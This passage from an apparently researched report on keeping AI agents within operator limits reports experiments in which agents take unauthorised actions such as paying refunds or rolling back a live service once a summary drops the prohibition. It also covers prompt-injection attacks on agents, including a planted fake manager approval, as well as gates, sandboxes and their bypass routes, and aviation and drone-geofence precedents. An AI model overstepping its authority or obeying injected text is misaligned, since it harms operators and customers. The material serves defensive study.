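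If the harness copies the rule back into the context word for word after every compaction, violations return to 0% for all seven models. This adds only about 47 tokens. In a test with three models, agents with the restored rule still completed 99% of the actions the rule permitted. The method doesn't work for implied limits, because they have no wording to copy.

### Separating the missing limit from the opportunity

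Chen's agents received a direct request to do the forbidden thing. Ying and colleagues tested whether an agent would do it unasked, in the course of a legitimate task that it could finish by permitted means. They varied three factors independently:

- **Pressure:** whether the task is urgent.
- **Missing limit:** whether a summary has replaced the original instructions and left out the prohibitions.
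- **Opportunity:** whether the agent can execute an action that the operator has not authorised. This is the gap *E* \ *A* between executable and authorised actions.

Each factor was either present or absent, which gives eight combinations. With six scenarios, five models and five repetitions, this made 1,200 runs in a simulated environment. A program recorded a violation only if an unauthorised action actually changed something. The table combines the runs with and without pressure:

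| | No forbidden action available | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| **Limit in the context** | 0% | 9.3% |
| **Limit missing** | 0% | 55.0% |

The two zeros follow from the experiment's design, since an agent cannot take a forbidden action that isn't available. The informative comparison is between 9.3% and 55.0%. Urgency had a smaller effect, raising the rate from 49.3% to 60.7% when the limit was missing and the opportunity was present.

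The 9.3% is 28 runs in which the agent had the limit in its context and still broke it. The published totals imply that all 28 came from one scenario, in which the agent must recover a lost file using "only resources belonging to forge-lab". That scenario produced 78 violations, but in only 50 of its runs was the limit missing and a forbidden source available. At least 28 of its violations therefore happened with the limit in context, and there were only 28 such violations across all six scenarios.

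Limits in other scenarios named the forbidden act directly, such as publishing a release without confirmation. The forge-lab limit named a category, so the agent had to work out that a particular file registry lay outside it. This difference in wording may explain the failures, although the scenarios also differed in other ways.

Ying and colleagues then ran ten new scenarios with and without the limit. Each scenario put the agent under pressure and made a forbidden action available. Agents took the forbidden action in 62% of the 250 runs without the limit and in none of the 250 runs with it. In one scenario, the agent could prepare a customer refund but had no authority to pay it. Agents transferred the money in 48% of the runs without the limit and in none with it.

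The last 100 new runs tested whether shortening the context is harmful in itself. In one of the four scenarios, the operator asks for a plan to restore an earlier version of a live service, forbids the agent to carry it out, and tells it to wait for the release owner if a preliminary check fails. The check then fails. The agent changed the live service when its summary omitted the prohibition and mentioned that a direct rollback was available. When the summary kept the prohibition, the same model asked the release owner for a decision. Across the four scenarios, agents violated the limits in 87% of runs when the summary omitted them, and in none when the summary kept them or the agent had the full history.

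The 87% figure overstates the risk of an ordinary compaction, because Ying and colleagues wrote the summaries to omit the limits and chose the four scenarios with the most violations out of the ten. Multiplying the 37% of prohibitions that Salle and colleagues found missing by the 62% violation rate across all ten scenarios gives a combined risk of about 23%. This estimate is crude, because the two figures come from different models and tasks, and it applies only where a forbidden action is both available and useful.

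### How far the results agree

The agents mostly respected a limit that was explicit, specific and still in the context. They did worse when they had to infer the limit, and worst when a summary had removed it. The main exception is the weak effect of explicit limits in OverEager-Gen's main set. Perhaps some explicit statements in those scenarios were too easy to overlook or too far from the trap, but Qu and colleagues did not test this.

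A limit that was stated and then lost leads to more violations than one that nobody ever stated, probably because the forbidden actions are of different kinds. AuthorizationBench's forbidden actions are often unnecessary extras, such as a forum post, whereas a rollback or a refund is the obvious next step towards the goal and is wrong only because of the operator's instruction. In Chen's experiment, agents that had never received the rule took the prohibited action 47% of the time, because most of the requests were ordinary office work. Training these agents to be more obedient would not help, because they aren't disobeying anything.

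None of these tests measures how often agents overreach in normal use, because their designers built the tasks to tempt agents into overreaching. Every AuthorizationBench task includes a forbidden action that the agent could take and something that pushes the agent towards it. At AuthorizationBench's rate of 19.2%, the refund agent, which handles 500 requests a day, would overstep about once a day if one request in 100 were like this, and almost ten times a day if one in 10 were. The shop would have to check its own records to see which estimate is closer. The AuthorizationBench runs were also limited to five minutes and 35 turns, so they exclude the long sessions in which compaction matters most.

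Even the best result, zero violations in 250 runs, is statistically compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 1.5%. That rate may be acceptable for a rule about the tone of an email, but an operator would want payments and deletions to sit behind a gate that blocks the action whatever the model produces.

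## Limits enforced outside the model

An **enforced limit** is one that software or infrastructure outside the model imposes, so it holds whatever the model decides. It removes a forbidden action from *E*, the set of executable actions, whereas an instruction only makes the action less likely. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) argues against putting security rules in the prompt, because they then share an input with the untrusted text they should control, and that text can override them.

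### One refund and six places to stop it

Suppose a customer paid 60 euros for order 4417, and the refund agent misreads her message and tries to refund 90 euros. The tool call passes through six points where something could stop it.

1. **The list of tools.** The harness offers the model certain tools and runs no others. This guarantees that the agent cannot call a tool that is missing from the list, but the check covers only the tool's name. The agent needs the payment tool for its job, so the call passes. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) gives a similar case from server administration, where a routine tool for changing how many copies of a service are running shuts the service down if the number is zero.
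2. **The gate.** The gate sees the whole call, including the order number and the amount, and can look up the shop's records. It guarantees that no call passing through it breaks one of its rules. The cap is 100 euros, so 90 passes unless somebody also wrote a rule that compares the refund with the price paid.
3. **The credential.** The payment provider acts only on requests that carry a valid key. In *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), a separate program holds the credentials and the services reject all others, so an agent cannot go round the check by contacting a service directly. A key with narrow rights can also rule out whole kinds of action, such as payments to new accounts. But a key that permits refunds permits wrong refunds too.
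4. **The operating-system sandbox.** The operating system sees which files, programs and connections a process tries to use. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, its restrictions also bind every program that a command starts, so a script written by the agent is no way out. The sandbox can protect the staff roster from changes, but it cannot distinguish a refund of 90 euros from one of 60.
5. **The network filter.** A filter outside the sandbox sees the address a program wants to reach. It can guarantee that customer data do not go directly to an unknown server. The payment provider is an approved address, so the refund passes.
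6. **The receiving service.** The provider knows that the customer paid 60 euros and can refuse to return 90. Its check applies whichever program sent the request, including one that bypassed the gate. It does not know whether the shop has staff on duty or whether the jug was really broken.

Each limit should therefore be enforced where the information needed to check it is available. The provider can compare a refund with the original payment, but only the shop's own gate can apply the condition about staff.

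### What a guarantee requires

A gate guarantees a limit only if every route to the action passes through it, the agent cannot edit the gate's rules, and an error in the gate blocks the action.

Establishing that every route passes the check is hard. *Governed MCP* (2026), which puts a gate into an operating system for agents, withdraws an earlier claim that all 123 paths went through the gate, after six were found that did not. Commercial products have similar gaps. Anthropic's documentation page *sandbox environments* warns that the sandbox around individual shell commands doesn't cover Claude Code's built-in tools, external tool servers or hooks (scripts that run automatically at set moments). To put these behind the same boundary, the user has to run the whole program inside a sandbox. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) describes a more dependable arrangement for network traffic, in which the operating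 system lets a tool connect only to the gate's address, so a connection by any route the developer forgot fails.

The facts that the rules use need protection too. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues describe a gate that takes its facts from the live database and its own records, never from text that a tool returns. A message claiming that a manager has approved a refund therefore has no effect. A customer's confirmation counts only once, and only for the exact action the customer saw.

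Errors are easy to get wrong. Suppose a rule blocks a refund if the order already has one, and the refund database doesn't respond. A careless program might treat "no record found" as "no earlier refund" and pay. Sankar and colleagues' gate separates a failed lookup from a negative answer:

allow ⇔ (a permission applies) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition applies) ∧ (no check failed with an error)

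The gate is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A proof shows that the gate's decisions match the formal meaning of the rules, but not that the rules match the written policy or that the database is correct.

Some developers instead let a call through when a gate crashes, as Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) do in *Reason Less, Verify More*, so that a bug in the gate does not block legitimate work. That is reasonable in a benchmark or for looking up delivery times, but a shop would want its payment gate to block calls if it crashed.

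### Rules about history

The gate has to keep a running total to enforce the shop's daily limit of 2,000 euros, because the limit can't be checked from a single call. A gate that keeps this kind of record is **stateful**. According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), most defences that developers ship with agents examine calls or prompts one at a time.

Reserving the money before paying stops two copies of the refund agent from jointly exceeding the daily limit. It also helps when the provider's answer never arrives. The gate that Sankar and colleagues built records a reservation before a call is sent and keeps it while the outcome is unknown, so if the agent tries again, the first payment still counts towards the day's total. But if the first payment did fail, that part of the day's allowance stays locked until somebody clears the entry.

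Rules in Sankar and colleagues' language can also depend on the order of events. The shop could require, for example, that the customer hasn't withdrawn her confirmation since she gave it.

For an agent with a shell, the history of a file can matter more than the command. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and then repeats the upload command. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows the first and blocks the second. It runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, holds back network requests, and observes which files the command reads and writes. When confidential data moves from one file to another, Tether carries the confidential label over with it. Tether makes the changes permanent and releases the requests only if the rules permit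 everything the command did.

### When blocking an action raises success

Reddy and colleagues found a case where a gate improved both safety and usefulness. They used the airline part of τ²-bench, whose tools accept any well-formed request even if the airline's policy forbids it. In 78% of the agent's failures, the final database was wrong although no tool had reported an error. For example, the agent might cancel a ticket against the airline's policy and then tell the customer that the cancellation succeeded.

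In one experiment, four small programs, called gates, compared each proposed change with the current database. One blocked cancellations that the fare rules did not allow. With the gates, the success rate of GPT-4o mini, an older, inexpensive model, rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 attempts. A repeat with 15 new attempts per task gave almost the same gain. The model's chance of solving a task five times out of five rose from 8% to 26%. The gain came mostly from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. The change in the other 24 tasks was small enough to be due to chance.

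In one task, the customer lies to get a cancellation. Agents with the gates handled it correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without them did so in at most one of 16. The gate reads the booking from the database, so the customer's story cannot affect its decision.

The gates differed greatly in quality. In an audit, all 161 calls that the cancellation gate blocked were real violations, but only 2 of the 42 that the baggage gate blocked were. Reddy and colleagues credit nearly the whole gain to the cancellation gate. It was the only gate whose removal lowered success, but the drop was just 2 points, so the evidence is weaker than their claim suggests.

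Gates like these do not help in several situations:

- The tool already refuses forbidden requests. In the retail part of the benchmark, agents succeeded in 40 of 64 attempts without gates and 37 with them, a difference that could be chance.
- The agent seldom breaks the rules, so there is little to block.
- The rule needs judgement, and no program can decide it from the database.
- The agent cannot find another way. In one airline task, it kept repeating blocked requests and failed all five attempts.

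Sankar and colleagues found no similar gain, perhaps because violations were rare. Without a gate, their agents, which used five Qwen models, executed calls that broke the formal rules in only 28 of about 1,390 conversations. The gate stopped all such calls. The agents succeeded 72.7% of the time without the gate and 70.9% with one that told them which rule a call had broken, a difference that could be due to chance. When the gate refused calls without giving a reason, success fell to 68.9%. But newer models still cause some silent errors. Reddy and colleagues' gates raised GPT-5.2's success from 61.2% to 71.6%, although the researchers ran that experiment only once, and the true gain could plausibly be close to zero.

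### Assuming that the agent is already hijacked

Most security tests plant malicious text and count how often the agent obeys it. The result depends on both the strength of the gate and the model's own resistance. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, removed the model's resistance from the test by assuming that an attacker already controls the agent and can make it propose any call. They then asked whether the rules permit any sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal.

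In Sapien, a language model drafts new rules for each task from the user's request and the tools' documentation. It does this before the agent reads any email or web page, so text planted there cannot influence the rules. For the request "refund the person who sent me money last week", a list of permitted tools would have to include the payment tool, which would let a hijacked agent pay any amount to anyone. Sapien's rules can require the agent to list last week's transactions first, and then permit a payment only to a sender and for an amount in that list.

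On AgentDojo's short tasks, Sapien ruled out 93–95% of 949 attacks, depending on the model, while a list of tools chosen for each task ruled out 83–87%. For Toolathlon, a benchmark of long office and software tasks, Tiffany and colleagues wrote 212 attacks that abuse the tools the task needs. The gap was wider there. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Sapien ruled out 64.6% of the attacks and the tool list 32.4%. On each benchmark, more than four-fifths of the attacks that remained possible depended on meaning, usually the content of a file or message, which ordinary code cannot judge.

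Sapien's agents completed 1 to 5 fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than unrestricted agents did. They also took longer, averaging 679 seconds per Toolathlon task instead of 548, mostly because writing the rules took time. The refund agent does the same job every day, so the shop could avoid most of that delay by having the agent's rules written once and asking a person to review them.

### Rules or a model as the judge

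A gate can also ask a language model whether to allow a call. In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) gave the same structured facts about tools and tasks to three judges: a set of logical rules, a conventional hand-written program and a language model. All three decided all 20 test scenarios correctly. Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios together with the rules, so the perfect scores are weak evidence of how the judges would perform on unfamiliar cases.

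Further tests with parts of the policy removed are more informative, because they showed that having a complete policy mattered more than whether a hand-written program or a language model applied it. Without explicit rules about combinations of actions, the program still judged all 12 single calls correctly, but in four of the eight multi-step cases it allowed a forbidden workflow, such as reading database records and then posting to an outside service. The language model's score fell to 15 correct decisions out of 20 when its prompt no longer spelled out the rules.

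Sistla and colleagues found a larger difference between judges on recorded runs of coding agents. Tether blocked all 344 attacks of the kinds it can model and wrongly stopped 4.7% of harmless runs. Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews each action, caught 91.6% of the attacks and stopped 9.7% of harmless runs. With Tether's rules added to its instructions, Auto Mode caught 89.2% of the attacks and stopped 3.5% of harmless runs. Part of the difference arose because Auto Mode missed attacks hidden inside scripts. It checked the command that started a script, while Tether monitored what the script did.

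### The case against relying on enforcement

Ravindran and Deochake write that "determinism is not the same as correctness". A gate applies a wrong rule as reliably as a right one, and the errors in rules that NOMOS compiled from written policies show how easily rules can be wrong. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveyed 39 papers and found that none of the proposed enforcement methods deals with mistakes by the person who writes the policy.

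Correct rules can still be too strict. Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, measured what each additional check would have cost by replaying recorded AgentDojo runs:

| Checks | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks with at least one flagged call |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – |
| List of tools for the task | 10.2% | 16.2% |
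| List and limits on arguments | 5.5% | 32.9% |
| Full audit, including the order of steps | 3.3% | 40.4% |

The tool list provides most of the protection, and each later check adds less while flagging many more ordinary tasks. These results come from a 2024 model. When Shavit tried 20 attacks on GPT-5.2 without any defence, none succeeded, so these limits may benefit a current agent less while still flagging ordinary tasks.

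Sankar and colleagues report an extreme case from a second benchmark, where their strictest policy let agents read records but change nothing. The policy cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also cut the completion rate for ordinary tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecoms, where tasks rarely required changes, the same policy did not reduce task completion. *Kairos* (2026) traces part of the problem to gates that can only release or refuse a call. Such a gate has to decide immediately, often without knowing what the user intended, so it must err towards either allowing too much or refusing too much. The paper proposes holding back an action's effects and deciding later.

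Mondl and colleagues warned that developers may turn off protection that is too strict. Rashidi describes users having to choose between constantly approving actions and giving the agent unrestricted access. A gate that stops two in five ordinary tasks makes unrestricted access tempting.

An agent can also take a permitted action that is wrong, such as refunding 60 euros for a jug that arrived intact. A gate on tool calls does not check replies to customers. In Sankar and colleagues' tests, attacks that caused harm through the text of a reply still succeeded in 30.2% of guarded customer-service and travel runs, compared with 41.0% of unguarded ones. Sandboxes have also failed in practice, and vendors have had to patch them.

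### Choosing between words and enforcement

| | Limit in words | Enforced limit |
|---|---|---|
| What it can cover | Anything a sentence can express | Conditions that software can check |
| If the model errs or an attacker controls it | It may fail | It holds if every route passes the check |
| In a case nobody foresaw | The model can use judgement | The default applies, however unsuitable |
| Usual causes of failure | The model misreads the limit, or a summary drops it | A rule is wrong, missing or too strict |
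| Suitable limits for the refund agent | Tone, when to ask a question, possible injury claims | Amounts, recipients, the daily total, access rights |

The limits most worth enforcing outside the model are those that a program can check exactly and whose violation would be damaging or hard to undo. Telling the agent about these limits is still useful. Tiffany and colleagues put each task's rules into the agent's context so that it can plan permitted steps instead of discovering the limits when its actions are refused.

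The shop can combine the two to enforce "pass possible injury claims to a colleague". Before each payment, the gate could ask a separate language model whether the customer's message mentions an injury, and hold the refund if it does. Sapien uses narrow questions like this, and a favourable answer can never permit a call that the other rules forbid. If the second model misses the cut hand, the customer might receive her 30 euros before anyone reads the claim, but the 100-euro cap still applies.

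## Flight envelope protection as a precedent

Airliners have had enforced limits for much longer than AI agents. The Airbus A320, certified in 1988, was the first civil aircraft whose computers had full authority over the flight controls. These computers sit between the pilot and the control surfaces, like a gate between an agent and its tools, and do not carry out every command. Accident investigators have since documented cases in which such limits acted on false data or stopped working.

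### The envelope and its limits

An aircraft's **flight envelope** is the range of conditions in which it can fly safely. Four quantities describe most of it:

- **Speed:** if the aircraft is too slow, the wings cannot carry its weight. If it is too fast, the air can damage the structure.
- **Angle of attack:** the angle at which the air meets the wing. A larger angle gives more lift up to a critical value, beyond which lift falls and the aircraft stalls.
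- **Bank:** the sideways tilt of the aircraft, as in a turn.
- **Load factor:** lift divided by weight. It is 1 g in level flight and rises when the pilot pulls up or turns steeply.

These quantities depend on one another. In a level turn, only the vertical part of the lift carries the weight, so the load factor *n* follows from the bank angle φ:

n = 1 / cos φ

A bank of 60 degrees gives 2 g, and 67 degrees gives about 2.6 g. Airliners must withstand at least 2.5 g, so a limit on bank also helps protect the structure.

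On a **fly-by-wire** aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which then command the control surfaces. The rules for this conversion are a **control law**. When everything works, an Airbus flies in "normal law", with these main limits:

| Quantity | Limit in normal law |
|---|---|
| Load factor | −1 to 2.5 g with the flaps in, 0 to 2 g with them out |
| Pitch (nose up or down) | 30° up, 15° down |
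| Bank | 67°, returning to 33° if the pilot lets go of the sidestick |
| Speed | Above the maximum operating speed, the computers raise the nose |
| Angle of attack | A maximum below the stall, which varies with speed |

The German accident investigation bureau (BFU, 2015) explains the last of these limits for the Airbus A321. When the angle of attack passes a threshold called AlphaProt, the sidestick begins to command the angle directly. If the pilot lets go, the computers bring the angle back to AlphaProt. If the pilot pulls all the way back, the angle rises to a second value, AlphaMax, and no further. Both values fall as the aircraft's Mach number (its speed relative to the speed of sound) rises. At Mach 0.675 they were 4.2 and 5.8 degrees.

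*Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014), a report by the French accident investigation agency BEA, concerns an Air France A321 that slowed unnoticed on approach to Paris in July 2012. The protection activated, and the flight ended without damage. Many cases where the protection works probably get little attention, so accident reports alone make it look worse than it is.

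### Hard limits and soft limits

Airbus uses **hard limits**, which the pilot cannot exceed with the sidestick while normal law is active. Boeing chose **soft limits** for its fly-by-wire aircraft. On a Boeing 777, the control wheel pushes back when the bank passes about 35 degrees, and the control column becomes heavier as the aircraft approaches a stall. A pilot who uses enough force can exceed either limit.

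The case for hard limits is that a frightened pilot has no time for fine judgement. If the ground suddenly appears ahead, an Airbus pilot can pull the sidestick fully back and get close to the best climb the aircraft can safely achieve. With a soft limit, the pilot has to judge how hard to pull.

The case for soft limits is that designers cannot foresee every emergency. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747, which had no such protection, fell about 30,000 feet after an engine problem. The crew recovered by pulling about 5 g, roughly twice the design limit, which damaged the tail but saved everyone on board. A hard limit of 2.5 g would have prevented that manoeuvre. Airbus has replied that a protected aircraft would not have entered the dive, which is a reasonable answer as long as the protection is working when the emergency starts.

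The shop can likewise set a hard limit, where the payment tool rejects every refund above 100 euros, or a soft limit, where the gate holds larger refunds until an employee approves them.

### Losing protection in stages

A computer that can overrule the pilot is dangerous if it has the wrong data. Airbus therefore removes protections in stages as equipment fails:

- **Normal law** provides all the protections.
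- **Alternate law** lacks some of them, including the hard limit on angle of attack. A stall warning remains.
- **Direct law** has none. The control surfaces move in proportion to the pilot's controls.

BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) describes how this works for airspeed on the A330, which has three independent measurements. The computers normally use the middle value. If one measurement strays too far from the others, they reject it and average the remaining two. If those two then disagree, the computers reject them as well and switch to a form of alternate law. They also switch if the value in use falls by more than 30 knots in one second.

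This design prevents the computers from acting on unreliable data, but it also tends to remove protection when pilots most need it. Ice, for example, can corrupt several measurements at once, leaving the pilots to fly by hand with unreliable instruments and fewer protections against their own mistakes.

### When the protection acts on false data

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth when one of its three air data units began sending false values. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report *In-flight upset* (2011), the unit was probably sending the value of one measurement under the label of another.

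For most measurements, the A330's computers used the middle of the three values, so one wild reading had no effect. They treated angle of attack differently because sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right side of the aircraft. In a sideslip, both could be wrong in the same way and outvote sensor 1 on the left. The computers therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, with a safeguard against sudden errors:

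1. If either sensor strayed too far from the middle value, the computers ignored both and kept using the last good figure for 1.2 seconds.
2. If the error lasted more than one second, they rejected the faulty unit for the rest of the flight.
3. At the end of the 1.2 seconds, they accepted the next average without first comparing the sensors.

This procedure handled almost every kind of error. It failed if a false reading lasted less than a second and another was present 1.2 seconds after the first began, as happened two minutes into the fault. Airbus's simulations reproduced the event with a false reading of 50.6 degrees and a true one of 2.3, which average about 26. The computers responded as if the aircraft were about to stall and moved the elevators 10 degrees to push the nose down, with 4 degrees coming from the stall protection and 6 from a function that counters a nose-up tendency at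 high speed.

For about 1.8 seconds, the captain's sidestick had no effect on the aircraft's pitch. Almost everyone without a seat belt hit the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. Less than three minutes later, the computers pushed the nose down again, though less sharply.

The flaw was in the code that handled bad data, not in the limit itself. A refund gate could have a similar flaw if it used a saved copy of an order during a database fault and then accepted the database's next response without checking it. The ATSB knew of no other case of the A330 failure in more than 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s. Airbus then redesigned the algorithm.

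Lufthansa Flight 1829, an A321 with 109 people on board, had a different sensor problem after leaving Bilbao on 5 November 2014. Two of its three angle-of-attack vanes froze during the climb at a reading of about 4.5 degrees. This was harmless at first, but as the aircraft accelerated, the AlphaProt threshold fell to 4.2 degrees, below the stuck reading.

When the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, the protection pushed the nose down, and the aircraft was soon descending at about 4,000 feet per minute. The captain stopped the descent by pulling the sidestick fully back, and had to keep pulling to hold the altitude. The third vane was working, but the computers used only the first two as long as both were available. About a minute after the descent began, the computers rejected the third vane because its readings differed from those of the other two.

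The crew found no procedure for this situation. Technicians on the ground suggested switching off one of the air data units with a frozen vane. That put the aircraft into alternate law and ended the unwanted push, 55 minutes after it began. A month later, Airbus issued an emergency procedure for such cases, and the European regulator made it mandatory.

The same fault can also leave a limit inactive. In 2008, two vanes on an A320 near Perpignan stopped moving because water from an earlier rinsing had frozen inside the sensors, the Flight Safety Foundation reported. When the crew later slowed the aircraft to test the stall protection, the stuck readings kept the protection from activating. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing all seven people on board.

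When Airbus designed the A330 and A340, it recognised that two sensors with the same error would outvote a correct one. It judged this "extremely improbable", which the certification guidance equates with less than once in a billion flight hours. Such estimates are unreliable because sensors in the same cold air, or washed by the same hose, do not fail independently. Checks on an agent also do not fail independently if they share one language model.

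### When the protection is gone

Air France Flight 447, an A330 with 228 people on board, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the speed shown on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot disconnected and the computers changed to alternate law, "reacting as designed", according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

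The co-pilot at the controls raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed. BEA explains that an A330 cannot stall in normal law, even if the pilot holds the sidestick fully back, but can stall in alternate law. An input that the computers would have contained a minute earlier was therefore dangerous. The left-hand speed display was correct again after 29 seconds, but the crew never recovered control. The aircraft stalled and hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

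The crew learned that protections were missing eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, when the other co-pilot read out "alternate law protections". But neither co-pilot recognised the approaching stall, so the announcement did not give them the understanding they needed of what the aircraft would no longer prevent.

The stall warning then became misleading. It sounded continuously for 54 seconds and stopped while the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. The system treats angle-of-attack readings as invalid when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, because the vanes need enough airflow to work. This rule prevents false alarms, but here it silenced the warning while the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot later correctly lowered the nose, the speeds became valid and the warning started again. Flying magazine reported that the investigators recommended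 reviewing how the warning works at very low speeds.

### What carries over to agents

In *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations*, Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2025) extend the idea of an envelope from movement to decisions. In their system, AI models interpret clues for search-and-rescue drones, and a separate check constrains the models' decisions based on probabilities and available resources. They present this as a complement to traditional safety envelopes, since a drone can stay within its flight limits and still go to the wrong place.

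A limit on decisions also needs accurate data. If the shop's daily refund counter sticks at 1,950 euros, the gate will block every refund above 50 euros, however little the agent has actually paid out, much as the frozen vanes caused the Lufthansa aircraft's protection system to keep pushing the nose down. If the counter sticks at zero, the daily limit never takes effect, as at Perpignan, and the agent can pay out far more than 2,000 euros in a day. The shop could compare the counter with the payment provider's total. A second copy of the shop's database would be a weaker check because it could contain the same error.

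*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes this dependence in what it calls an "envelope-constrained" safety claim. The developer claims that the system is safe within a validated envelope and moves to a safe state when a detector finds that it has left the envelope. The developer therefore needs evidence for both the detector and the agent.

Someone must also be able to override a faulty limit quickly. The Lufthansa crew could do so only indirectly, by disabling a sensor unit, and needed help from the ground to work out how. In December 2008, another Qantas crew had the same air data fault as Flight 72, but Airbus had since issued a procedure, and the crew switched off the faulty part of the unit after 28 seconds. The shop should also decide in advance who may suspend a rule and how. Switching off a whole system removes working protections too, and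 the Lufthansa aircraft flew the last 50 minutes of its flight without its hard limit on angle of attack. The override should therefore be narrow, such as suspending one rule for one order.

The agent should have no access to the override, just as it should not be able to edit the gate's rules. Aviation differs in that pilots can lift the limits that restrain them. This is acceptable because pilots are trained and accountable.

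When a limit stops working, that also has to be obvious to the people who rely on it. If a gate lets calls through when it crashes, as Reddy and colleagues' gates do, a day without refusals could mean that the agent behaved well or that nothing was checking it. The silent stall warning was ambiguous in the same way. A gate can avoid this by sending a regular signal that it is working. If the signal stops, "refunds above 100 euros are no longer blocked" is a more useful alert than "gate error", because an employee who reads it knows what to watch for.

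### Where the comparison breaks down

An aircraft's limits come largely from physics. A wing stalls at a certain angle whatever the airline's policy is, and the A330's computers check the angle-of-attack readings 25 times a second. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) defines an agent's envelope very differently. A run stays inside it only if, at every step *i*:

aᵢ ∈ Π ∧ domain(sᵢ) ⊆ Σ ∧ (every φ(sᵢ) holds) ∧ (every γ(sᵢ, aᵢ) holds)

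Here aᵢ is the action and sᵢ is the state. Π is the set of permitted actions, Σ the subject areas in which the agent may reason, φ a condition that must always hold, and γ a regulatory rule. People choose Π, Σ, φ and γ. The shop set its limit at 100 euros and could change it to 150, and no instrument can measure the right figure. An aircraft often shakes before it stalls, but there is no comparable warning before an agent pays 101 euros.

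Physics also makes it possible to calculate the effect of an action in advance. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) does this for a simulated aircraft with a learned controller. Its software calculates the result of each command and excludes commands that would break a physical limit, such as the maximum load factor. It also excludes commands that are safe for one step but lead to a state with no safe command left. The refund agent can reach a similar dead end if it promises a customer 80 euros when only 50 remain in the day's allowance. A gate can prevent that with simple arithmetic, but it cannot calculate what the customer will write next.

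Limits on amounts therefore resemble flight limits more closely than limits on meaning do. The shop can warn an employee when the day's refunds reach 1,800 euros, well before the agent hits the cap. The rule "Pass possible injury claims to a colleague" has no such scale, so the agent may break it in a single message without any earlier sign that it was close to doing so.

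## Drone geofencing as a precedent

A drone's **geofence** is software that keeps it out of forbidden airspace. It resembles an agent's envelope more closely than an airliner's protections do, because people draw its boundaries on a map and can later move them, while those protections enforce physical limits such as the wing's stall angle. DJI, the largest maker of civilian drones, began building no-fly zones into its products in 2013 and turned them into warnings between 2024 and 2026.

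### How a geofence works

The software compares the drone's position, which the drone calculates from satellite signals such as GPS, with a stored map. Each zone on the map has an outline, a range of heights and the times when it applies. The check works in four steps:

1. Before take-off, the drone or the pilot's app loads the map. If the drone is standing in a closed zone, the app warns the pilot or the motors refuse to start.
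2. In flight, the software keeps comparing the position with the map.
3. Near a boundary, it alerts the pilot. According to Parrot's *How to use the Geoawareness feature in FreeFlight 7?* (2023), drones from this French maker do so 10 seconds before entry. At 15 metres per second, that is 150 metres away.
4. A geofence with control over the flight then acts by itself. It may stop the drone and let it hover at the edge, or land it if it is already inside.

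European rules use separate terms for warning the pilot and enforcing a limit. In *Aerospace series* (2026), a standard from the European standards body CEN, **geo-awareness** warns the pilot, while **geofencing** prevents entry with an automatic manoeuvre.

Geofencing software has to act before the drone reaches the boundary. Suppose a drone flies at 15 metres per second, can brake at 5 m/s², and has a receiver whose position reading may be off by 5 metres. The drone needs 22.5 metres to stop, so the software has to start braking 27.5 metres before the boundary. A geofence that never lets a drone cross the boundary therefore also keeps it out of a strip of legal airspace.

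### Unlocking for authorised users

Some people have good reasons to fly in a closed zone, such as a surveyor working for an airport. DJI offered several kinds of zone, which differed in who could lift the restriction. The table combines DJI's description with *DJI Removes Majority Of Its Drone Geofencing Restrictions*, an account by the drone dealer heliguy.

| Zone | Who could unlock it |
|---|---|
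| Restricted zone, or no-fly zone | DJI, after an application and a manual review |
| Authorisation zone | A user with a verified DJI account |
| Enhanced warning zone | Any pilot, at the time of flight, without a verified account or an internet connection |
| Warning zone | Nobody needed to, because the app only showed a message |

The later policy change moved the no-fly zones from the first row to the third. The software still interrupts the pilot but no longer checks whether anyone has authorised the flight.

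### From no-fly zones to warnings

In 2015, after near misses at John F. Kennedy Airport in New York, Senator Chuck Schumer introduced a bill to require geofencing in every drone sold in America, but the bill stalled (Leswing, 2015). DJI meanwhile announced a mandatory update for its drones in the United States and Europe. A start-up called AirMap was helping DJI add temporary restrictions, such as those over stadiums during events (Fortune, 2015). DJI later extended its more advanced geofencing from 13 to 32 European countries and replaced AirMap there with another private supplier, Altitude Angel.

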